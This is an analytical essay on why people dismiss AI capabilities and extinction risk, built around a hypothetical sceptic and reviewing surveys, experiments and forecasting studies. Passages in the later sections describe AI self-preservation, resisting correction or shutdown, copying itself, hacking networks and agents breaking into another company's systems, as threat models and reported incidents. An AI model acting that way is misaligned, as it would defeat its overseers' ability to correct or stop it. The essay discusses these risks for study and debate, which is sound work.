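λ (lambda) is how far someone projects human difficulty onto AI. At 0 she judges AI on its own terms, and at 1 she judges it exactly as she would a person. If counting letters has a difficulty of 5 for people and 60 for a chatbot, someone with a λ of 0.8 puts the difficulty for the chatbot at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16. She thinks the task is easy for the chatbot, so she takes its failure as a very bad sign.

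To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test to adults online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. They defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it got about a fifth of them wrong regardless of how difficult they were for people.

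They then asked 911 people to work through ten of the questions and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. Participants earned more if their estimates were accurate.

| | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success of a random person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Estimated success of ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
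| Actual success of ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% |

The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to the truth. But people expected too much of it on easy questions and too little on hard ones, as the formula predicts.

In the next part, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering one hard question correctly, learned how it had done on a different question, and then gave a new estimate. Their estimates fell further after ChatGPT failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one, and rose further after it answered a hard question correctly than after it answered an easy one correctly. Difficulty mattered about twice as much after a success as after a failure. According to the regression results, failing an easy question lowered estimates by only about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one.

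The effect of silly mistakes was clearer in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of human-checked answers, so when it goes wrong, it gives a sound answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges, three with useful answers and then two with useless ones. Half the parents saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and half saw equally useless but stranger answers. When a user asked which car seat to buy, for example, the more reasonable answer explained where in the car to install a seat, and the stranger one discussed brands of baby food.

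Parents who saw the strange mistakes lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than those who saw the reasonable mistakes, and their trust fell by 75% more. At the end, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% went on to use Dewey in the next three weeks, compared with 3.3%. That last difference is much less certain than the others because it is about 6 people against 15. But Dewey was usually right, and users rated most of its answers very useful.

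People also seem to expect AI to make the same choices as humans. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, would choose on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

The same habit can make people trust AI too much. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI, seeing the result each time, and then decided who should do a final batch. The AI solved 66% of the problems, whether easy or hard, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best plan was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like manner, 34% of participants gave it every problem, compared with 15% when it was presented as an anonymous "black box".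 The two groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an earlier, larger sample also gave more work to Morgan.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux say that they didn't mean their results to describe the best models even then. Their findings about people can still hold, as long as AI keeps making mistakes that people wouldn't. But their participants were hardly dismissive, since they expected ChatGPT to do better than the average person at every level of difficulty. Projection can explain why a silly answer made Owen think less of AI. He would have had to generalise much further from that one answer than the participants did to conclude that "it will never do real work".

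Owen may also have stopped looking too early. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematical model, never using AI is always a stable choice, because a person who doesn't use it sees nothing that could correct his opinion of it, however low. Owen could stay wrong for years this way without fearing what he might find.

### Underestimating growth

Owen's "never" is a forecast, and people tend to underestimate how large a quantity will become when it grows by the same factor in each period, such as by doubling. This error is called exponential growth bias.

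Suppose you start with one cent and double your money 64 times. After 10 doublings you have $10.24, and after 20 you have about $10,500. After 32 you have about $43 million, which is still within the range of a lottery prize. After all 64 you have roughly $184 quadrillion, more than a thousand times what the world produces in a year, and half of it comes from the last doubling.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in 1975 that people who extend an exponentially growing series by intuition grossly underestimate it. Joris Lammers and colleagues found the same mistake in March 2020, when Americans tended to think that coronavirus cases were rising in a straight line. People whom the researchers told to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of the spread and were more supportive of social distancing. This suggests that some people who dismissed the virus had misunderstood the arithmetic.

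The bias could have a similar effect on opinions about AI. Imagine a system that can do tasks that take a person one minute, and that the length of task it can do doubles every six months. After two years it can do 16-minute tasks, so it still isn't much use in an office. Someone who assumed at that point that growth was linear would expect it to reach just under 40 minutes after five years. It would actually reach 1,024 minutes, or about two working days.

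That calculation only holds if the doubling continues. The bias makes people bad at working out where an exponential trend leads, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will follow such a trend. Someone who understands the penny example may still think that AI progress will slow down, as most fast growth eventually does. To find out whether Owen has the bias or expects a slowdown, one could ask him what would follow if the trend continued. If his number is far too low, the bias is affecting his judgement.

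### A long list of other biases

Davies and Roy-Stang describe several more biases that could make people underestimate AI's dangers. Because of the availability heuristic, people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, and they have no examples of human extinction to recall. Normalcy bias leads people to expect that life will go on as usual, even after a clear warning such as an evacuation order. People are also insensitive to scale. In one experiment, participants were willing to pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, so a warning about eight billion deaths may not move people much more than a warning about eight thousand.

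People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. In another experiment that Davies and Roy-Stang describe, people could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, or on drawing red all seven times from a bag with 90% red. The first bet has a 52% chance of winning (1 − 0.9⁷) and the second 48% (0.9⁷), but people consistently preferred the second. If AI could cause a catastrophe in many different ways, each unlikely, people might underestimate the total risk for the same reason.

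But people also overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, as those who bet on seven reds in a row did. If an AI catastrophe would require a long series of events, people may think it more likely than it is. Availability can also make the risk seem greater. Davies and Roy-Stang note that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may see AI as more dangerous. Their article is a literature review, and most of its discussion of AI consists of suggestions for future experiments. They also mention that researchers have named more than 200 biases. With so many to choose from, it is easy to find one that would explain any opinion about AI, including a correct one.

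The list also includes the ostrich effect, the tendency to avoid bad news. This is information avoidance, so it belongs to the avoidance account even though it is called a cognitive bias, because a cognitive bias isn't necessarily an innocent error.

### Experts who don't know the arguments

Ignorance of AI can't explain why people who build it dismiss the risk, but they could be ignorant of the arguments about risk. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) by surveying people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

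Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved system and that the risk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. They expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

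Many respondents didn't know basic ideas from AI safety research.

| Concept | What it means | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI that is more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to seek things like self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 21% | 63% |
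| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Respondents who knew these ideas were generally more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

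The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it look. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that others overstate the risk was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that Field was on, so they weren't a random selection of people who know the subject.

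A better test of ignorance is to give people the information and see whether they change their minds. Field did this by asking each respondent to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect. This is only weak evidence against the error account, because just 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and a short extract may not teach anyone a new subject.

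Some of the written comments came from people who understood the argument and rejected it. One respondent, who plainly knew what exponential growth is, objected to a text that extrapolated a trend. The respondent wrote that, by the same logic, Moore's law (the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) would end in transistors smaller than the shortest physically meaningful length.

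Field also reports that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were overstated. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent. They may think the danger is smaller than others claim but still worth someone's attention. That position is very different from Owen's view that the warnings are marketing.

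### How dislike could lead to dismissal

On the hostility account, Owen may have all the information he needs. He dislikes AI, and his low opinion of what it can do comes from the dislike. Some people who worry about AI fear that this could happen to the public at large, in three steps:

1. **People come to dislike AI.** They lose work to it, or phone the bank and can't get past a chatbot.
2. **They stop believing that it can do much.** Many people find it hard to admit that something they detest is good at anything.
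3. **They stop believing that it is dangerous.** If AI can't sort their email properly, they see no reason to think that it could take over the world.

The process could reinforce itself. A company worried about annoying its customers might hide its use of AI or buy the cheapest version, and then people who dislike AI would seldom knowingly encounter good AI.

Psychologists have some evidence that disliking a technology leads people to think less of its merits. Melissa Finucane and colleagues reported in 2000 that people tend to judge a technology's risks and benefits by a single feeling about it. When the researchers told participants that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits, participants tended to conclude that its risks were small, although they had read nothing new about the risks. We would therefore expect people who dislike AI to see few benefits in it.

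But the same research suggests that disliking a technology makes it seem more dangerous, so dislike of AI would pull Owen in two directions. He could resolve this by believing in harms that don't require a very powerful machine, such as fake videos, stolen artwork and wasted electricity, while rejecting extinction, which does. If he despises AI companies, a warning that their product could defeat humanity may also sound to him like praise for the product, which would explain why he calls it marketing.

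Polls suggest that few people take all three steps. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, yet few chose the most dismissive answer about AI's threat to humanity, so most people who distrust the industry must take the danger at least a little seriously. Dislike may explain why some people dismiss the risk, but it seems to accompany worry more often than dismissal.

### Misreading evidence that one dislikes

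Asking people what they think of AI can't show whether dislike distorts their judgment, since they may dislike it because they think it works badly. To test this, researchers need to give people evidence with a known correct interpretation and see whether those who dislike AI misread it more often.

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, and his colleagues showed 1,111 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the large number 223 makes the cream look effective. Many participants misread the results, and those who were good with numbers did better.

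Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Liberals and conservatives were both more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, and the difference was largest among people who were good with numbers. Later attempts to repeat that last finding have had mixed results. If it is right, skill with numbers can help people explain away results they dislike, so clever and well-informed people can do this too.

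In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) applied this kind of test to AI in two preregistered online experiments with German citizens. Participants had to draw a conclusion from simple statistics about how well an AI system allocated parking permits, drove cars or predicted which prisoners would reoffend. Hemesath and Tepe expected people to read the statistics correctly more often when the result suited them.

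They compared two possible reasons for misreading the figures. People might be influenced by their political preference for more or less government regulation of AI, or by their general attitude towards AI, which covers how useful and safe it seems and how it makes them feel. General attitudes had a substantial effect in all three cases, whereas views about regulation had an effect only in some. People therefore seem to misread good news about AI if they dislike it and bad news if they like it.

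This is the most direct evidence that feelings about AI can distort what people conclude about its abilities, but it doesn't show which feelings are responsible. Hemesath and Tepe's definition of a negative attitude includes concern that AI makes errors or that people will use it unethically, as well as discomfort and finding AI sinister. Someone could score high out of contempt for the technology or fear of it, so the result fits both the hostility and avoidance accounts. The figures people misread were also about parking permits, and the same people may judge the largest risks, such as human extinction, quite differently.

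### Group loyalty

Kahan attributes the handgun result to people protecting their place in a group, which he calls identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on crime, but he can lose friends over an opinion they reject, so he has more to gain from agreeing with the people around him than from being right. The same is true of AI. If all Owen's friends are illustrators who hate image generators, saying that the latest one is impressive would hurt his standing with them, and he would get no credit for being right.

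Group loyalty probably explains less about the public's views on AI than about its views on guns. Hemesath and Tepe note that in earlier studies people's political ideology did little to predict how they wanted governments to regulate AI, although it strongly predicts their views on welfare or taxes. They suggest politicians hadn't argued about AI enough for voters to learn their side's position. In the United States, large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans say they are concerned about technology's effects. That could change if President Trump's supporters adopt his description of the warnings as a "hoax".

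Loyalty to smaller groups may matter more. In some left-wing circles, saying that AI works sounds like taking the side of the companies that sell it. Among technology founders, saying that AI might kill everyone can be equally awkward, since they have staked their careers on the belief that it will make people richer and freer. The left-wing circles would mostly dismiss AI's capability, while the founders would dismiss its risk and make large claims about its capability.

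In the 2026 Transformer article that traced the autocomplete view to Emily Bender, Dan Kagan-Kans argued that much of the left had dismissed AI and was missing out as a result. His account of how the view spread fits group loyalty well. It also fits plain error, since people who rely on a trusted magazine for information about AI will be wrong when the magazine is wrong. If they kept repeating the view after seeing good evidence against it, that would be a sign of loyalty.

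In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had already given an answer that many on the left would accept. They argue that promises of a golden age and warnings of extinction both exaggerate what the companies' products can do and distract people from harm to workers, artists and anyone subject to automated decisions. On this view, left-wing critics have paid close attention to AI and object to how its makers describe it. Distrust of a company can also be a sensible inference from its record, in which case it belongs to the disagreement account. But a bad company can make a powerful product, so an argument about the makers' motives can't establish that AI is weak.

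### Disliking the remedy

People can also reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in a 2014 article of that name. In one of their experiments, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, and others about one based on the free market.

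Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise by at least that much when the remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The Democrats' answers didn't depend on the remedy. However, the effect isn't confined to one side of politics. In a separate experiment about violent break-ins, people who favoured gun control played down the problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

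The Republicans in both groups had read the same climate forecast. If they had rejected it because a hotter world was too upsetting to think about, changing the remedy should have made no difference. The difference Campbell and Kay found is therefore evidence that people were reasoning towards a conclusion they wanted, and that fear of the problem wasn't their main reason for rejecting the forecast.

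The usual proposals for dealing with AI risk include government licences for powerful systems, international treaties and a halt to development. Someone who hates government interference has a reason to hope that the danger is imaginary, and so does an investor who would lose money in a halt. Someone on the left might object to a different remedy, such as leaving safety to a few companies that claim to be more responsible than the rest. All of these people might take the risk more seriously if it came with a remedy they liked.

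Most Americans, though, support at least one remedy: independent safety standards. Solution aversion is therefore more likely to explain dismissal among people with strong political views or a financial stake than among the general public. It can also be hard to separate from dread when the remedy is personal. An AI researcher who took the danger seriously might have to give up her career, and she could be avoiding that prospect as much as disagreeing with it.

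### Why motivated reasoning isn't yet denial

The error account and the hostility account differ on how Owen came to his view. On the error account, he says "just autocomplete" because he remembers a weak chatbot or a silly mistake, and "never" because he doesn't know how fast the technology is changing. He calls warnings of doom marketing because the only ones he has heard came from people with something to sell. He would be interested to learn otherwise, and perhaps slightly embarrassed.

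On the hostility account, a man who calls AI "just marketing" enjoys saying it. "Just" belittles the product, "marketing" insults the people who make it, and his friends probably laugh. If someone showed him a system doing real work, he would look for faults and might well point out who had lost a job because of it. He could do all this without privately suspecting that AI will kill him.

If Owen applies stricter standards to good news about AI than to bad news, that is evidence of motivated reasoning but not yet of denial, because his motive could be hostility, loyalty to friends or dislike of regulation.

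## The case that dismissal is a reasoned judgement

Someone with none of these motives may still dismiss AI because he has considered the arguments and found them weak. If that is true of Owen, the right response is a better argument, since speculating about his fears doesn't address his reasons.

After Louis Rosenberg accused sceptics of denial, Emily Bender wrote in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026) that people use the word to dismiss resistance to AI out of hand. She says they portray critics as afraid, under-informed or wishful, and that critics are none of these. She and others reject the premises that "AI" is a single thing, that it is inevitable and that it will bring unlimited productivity.

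Bender was also answering Ethan Mollick, a business school professor. He had said on a podcast that critics who call AI a scam that is going away were leaving themselves out of the conversation about its harms. She replied that she and Alex Hanna had written a book about those harms, and she also mentioned activists who oppose enormous data centres, unions that resist technology their members had no say in, and artists who fight the theft of their work.

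These examples count against the avoidance account, since people who can't bear to think about a subject don't usually make it their job. But Bender can speak only for herself and her colleagues, and the same argument doesn't apply to Owen, who hasn't written a book or joined a campaign.

Bender's reply also leaves open what AI can do. Mollick wanted critics to try the hardest possible cases of making AI work, and she answered that it isn't her job to do the companies' testing for them. That is a fair reason not to spend her time on it. But a union can object to a machine that works perfectly, and Bender herself says that whether AI is "a thing" isn't the conversation we need to have, so her objections don't support Owen's forecast that AI "will never do real work".

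### Objecting to who sets the terms

Prospect, a British magazine, published an essay with a similar argument about danger after the alarm of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic that month, was 27 and fairly junior. His colleague Evan Hubinger supported his warning. The essay criticises journalists for assuming that the people who build AI must know best. When the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the television programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter was too stunned to question him.

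The Prospect essay objects more to how the debate is framed than to anyone's probability estimates. It argues that AI companies have exploited a long tradition of stories about dangerous artificial beings. It traces that tradition back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and says that Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity, adapted it to the age of mass production. It argues that regulators who prepare for such a scenario may neglect existing harms, such as lost jobs, stolen creative work and the power of a few companies.

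This is far from Owen's position. The essay calls the risks of AI "very real" and accepts that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, though perhaps not easily. It is also right that people who build a technology aren't automatically good at predicting its effects on the world.

The history of the fear is weaker evidence, because a danger can appear in fiction first and still be real. Novelists described atomic bombs decades before physicists built one. The essay also discusses at length whether machines could be conscious or think as people do. But a machine might not need awareness to be dangerous. The essay notes that nobody thought IBM's Deep Blue was conscious when it beat the world chess champion in 1997.

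### The argument for extinction and three popular replies

The fullest examination of the popular objections comes from philosophers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected objections from newspapers, blogs and interviews and rewrote them as premises and conclusions. They also set out the reasoning that the critics reject:

1. **People can't say exactly what they want.** King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then couldn't eat.
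2. **Almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources.** It can't finish its task if someone switches it off.
3. **It may improve its own design.** Each version would be better at improving the next, until the system far exceeded human ability. Writers call this an intelligence explosion.
4. **It resists correction.** People notice that it isn't doing what they meant and try to change it or shut it down.
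5. **They fail, because it is far more capable than they are.**

Swoboda and colleagues describe another route to extinction that skips most of these steps, in which someone uses AI to design a deadly pathogen.

The most common objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Critics say it attracts investment, lets executives dominate the debate and draws politicians' attention to hypothetical machines. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than talk of extinction. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs may exist. For example, money spent on removing bias from training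 data might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

Even if the distraction were serious, it wouldn't show that the danger is small. The objection is about what people should pay attention to, so someone can accept it and still think that AI might kill everyone.

Other critics argue that AI is dangerous only when people are reckless, gullible or malicious with it. Since there are already good reasons to guard against those failings, they see little need to study superintelligence. But researchers working separately might each act carefully and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A critic can answer that combining them carelessly is a human failing too. However, if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the claim doesn't help us prevent one. Finding out which failings matter most may require studying the scenarios that the critic wants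 to set aside.

The most direct objection to the danger itself is that people will have many chances to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, much as we need plants for oxygen, so it would have reason to keep us alive until machines could run the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the threat and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could be an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

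Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would expect people to try to switch it off. It could copy itself elsewhere, make money on financial markets and break into military networks. Stopping development earlier would be more promising, but developers would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before they finished it, and their competitors would have to stop too. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

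The reply about the off switch is partly circular. If a superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly everything, including deception and hacking, then it can get round their defences. A sceptic can accept that and still doubt that anyone will build such a machine soon, or that it would arrive before people had practice with weaker ones. Refuting these three objections therefore doesn't establish that extinction is likely, and Swoboda and colleagues say that other arguments exist. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which takes a side in the debate.

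### Who profits and who has been wrong before

Uuk's employer is a reason to check his reasoning, but it can't make a sound argument unsound. The same is true of the commercial interests of AI companies, whose warnings Owen calls marketing. Owen's suspicion is reasonable up to a point, and we can work out how much he should discount the warnings because of it.

Suppose that before seeing new evidence, Owen thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is gravely dangerous (his prior). He thinks companies would issue warnings 90% of the time if AI were gravely dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't, because frightening talk attracts investors. The probability that AI is gravely dangerous and companies warn about it is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, and the probability that it isn't and they warn anyway is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. After hearing a warning, he should raise his estimate to 9 ÷ (9 + 54), or about 14%.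 If he distrusts companies so much that he thinks they would be equally likely to warn either way, he should ignore the warning and stay at 10%, but that distrust gives him no reason to drop to zero.

It also isn't obvious whether an AI company gains more from stressing risks or from playing them down. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down. In 2024, according to whistleblowers, OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop its staff from telling regulators about safety problems, which a company trying to advertise danger would be unlikely to do. But unlike a warning that cigarettes kill, a warning that an AI could overpower humanity also makes the product sound impressive.

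Sceptics also point out that forecasts about technology often fail. Prospect reports that some researchers in the 1950s expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. It took about forty years to build a machine that could beat the world chess champion, and that machine could do nothing else. This is a good reason to discount confident predictions of when general AI will arrive.

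But forecasts can be too low as well as too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, war and disease. It has results for 38 of the 172 questions. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what then happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
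|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Assuming that technology always disappoints would have worked well for predicting hydrogen but badly for predicting AI.

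The superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, but that doesn't discredit their low estimates of extinction risk. Across all 38 questions they were about as accurate as specialists in their own fields, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how much long-term risk they saw. Accuracy on short-term questions, such as one about a mathematics test in 2025, may have little to do with accuracy about the year 2100.

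### When sceptics study the case for worry

If scepticism came from ignorance or from refusing to look, it should fade when people study the other side's case. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the institute's structured debate between 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity and 11 who were worried. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters recruited from the 2022 tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

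Over eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and wrote forecasts. Every two weeks each sceptic had a video call with a worried participant, and the two tried to summarise each other's views and identify where they disagreed. The sceptics also read a long series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

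| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance that AI will outdo people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

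Two months of argument hardly changed the sceptics' minds. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them put this down to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out, not to the sceptics' arguments.

The participants seem to have understood one another. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and people's summaries of their opponents' views largely matched what the opponents said themselves. The sceptics thought that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is extremely hard, and that the case for danger rested on theory without examples. Many of them expected AI to become very powerful but thought 2100 was too soon for it to cause human extinction.

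The argument that many separate things must go wrong is partly arithmetic. If a catastrophe requires six events, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The worried side replied that the individual chances may be much higher, and at 90% each the total is 53%. They also replied that survival requires many things to go right. For instance, someone has to solve the technical problem of controlling AI, and competing companies have to use the solution.

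These differences went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. None of these starting points is irrational, and eight weeks of discussion is unlikely to change them.

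The sceptics said what would change their minds. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. McKee and Diethelm thought that a sceptic, unlike a denier, would change their view when new evidence arrived, and these sceptics had at least specified in advance what evidence would do so.

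Their small estimates also explain why they moved so little. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to be persuaded. If she thought there was a 20% chance of soon learning something that would raise her estimate to 1%, her estimate should already be at least 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%, twice what it is. A person who reasons correctly from a low estimate can therefore look to an opponent much like one who refuses to listen.

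The debate is good evidence that informed people can understand the case for extinction by 2100 and still reject it. Information avoidance is also an unlikely explanation for these sceptics' views, since they spent about 80 hours on the subject, although the institute paid them. The debate can't rule out bias. Nobody measured how the participants felt, and Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible reason why they converged so little. Each side also said it would be strongly influenced if people like themselves changed their minds, which could reflect group loyalty or ordinary trust in people whose judgement they respect.

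Newcomers may respond differently. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Over about an hour, Soares argued that advanced AI would kill everyone and Kestin raised objections. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

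Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the end of the world. The 89 people who answered both surveys put the risk at around 50% before the talk, so they were hardly dismissive. Even so, as in the structured debate, new arguments had the most effect on people who hadn't heard them before. If Owen is a newcomer, a good talk might change his mind, but a sceptic who already knows the arguments will probably need new evidence.

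### What the record shows and what it leaves open

Rejecting a claim can only be denial if the claim is well supported. Some claims about AI's abilities now are. AI has performed at gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year. A person who says that AI can only repeat what it has read, and could never solve a hard problem it hadn't seen before, has to explain that result. Kestin and Soares also cite a 2026 paper on an AI contribution to theoretical physics.

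The same goes for the claim that AI can only talk. Whatever the flaws in the test, when OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems, their actions had effects outside the conversation. The incident alone doesn't meet the sceptical forecasters' condition, which was that evaluators find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But it makes their complaint that the danger is purely theoretical harder to defend than it was in 2023.

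None of this establishes when general AI will exist. The median date on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is 2050, and a person who expects general AI much later is disagreeing with a forecast. It is just as uncertain whether there will be an intelligence explosion. Some experts think that AI will improve AI research so much that capabilities rise sharply, and the Forecasting Research Institute devoted a round of questions to the idea. But each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or depend on experiments and factories that take time however capable the software is.

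The risk of extinction is the least settled, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control, and a mean of 16.2%. The structured debate ended with medians of 0.12% in one group and 20% in the other.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, which a single probability hides. Suppose one face of a die has a star, two are blank, and three may or may not have a star. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably say one in six, because you know of only one star. If asked whether a star could come up, you could reasonably say four in six, because four faces might have one. Similarly, a sceptic who says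 there is little firm evidence that AI will cause extinction and an alarmed researcher who says little rules it out may both be right, but neither has grounds for saying it will never happen.

Opinions about AI therefore differ in how much explaining they need.

| What someone says | How it compares with the evidence | Does it need a psychological explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| "AI companies exaggerate what is coming." | Many experts forecast slower progress than the companies do | No |
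| "General AI is fifty years away." | Later than the median forecast, but the date is unknown | No |
| "The chance of extinction by 2100 is one in a thousand." | Close to the median of well-informed sceptics | No |
| "We should deal with present harms first." | A judgement about priorities, which no forecast can refute | No |
| "AI has never solved a hard problem." | Contradicted by public results | Yes, if the speaker knows of the results |
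| "AI could not possibly cause grave harm." | Far more certain than the sceptical forecasters were | Yes, if the speaker means it literally |

A "yes" in the last column means that good reasons can't account for the opinion. Denial could explain it, but so could missing information, hostility or overconfidence. A speaker whose opinion gets a "no" may still have reasoned badly. Owen, for example, might say "one in a thousand" because a friend did. But to call that denial, an accuser would first have to show that the true figure is higher, and nobody can do that yet.

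Good reasons can't support the "never" in Owen's remark. One way to find out whether that claim is his considered opinion is to ask him what result would make him give it up, as the institute asked its sceptics.

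## Whether dread makes people disbelieve: evidence from outside AI

The avoidance account can only be right about Owen if people sometimes find a claim harder to believe because it is unpleasant. Psychologists have had trouble demonstrating that this happens, though most of us assume it does.

Everyday examples don't settle whether dread makes people disbelieve. A smoker who expects to escape lung cancer may be comforting himself, or he may be generalizing from an uncle who smoked until he was ninety. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change how much people want an outcome while keeping the evidence the same.

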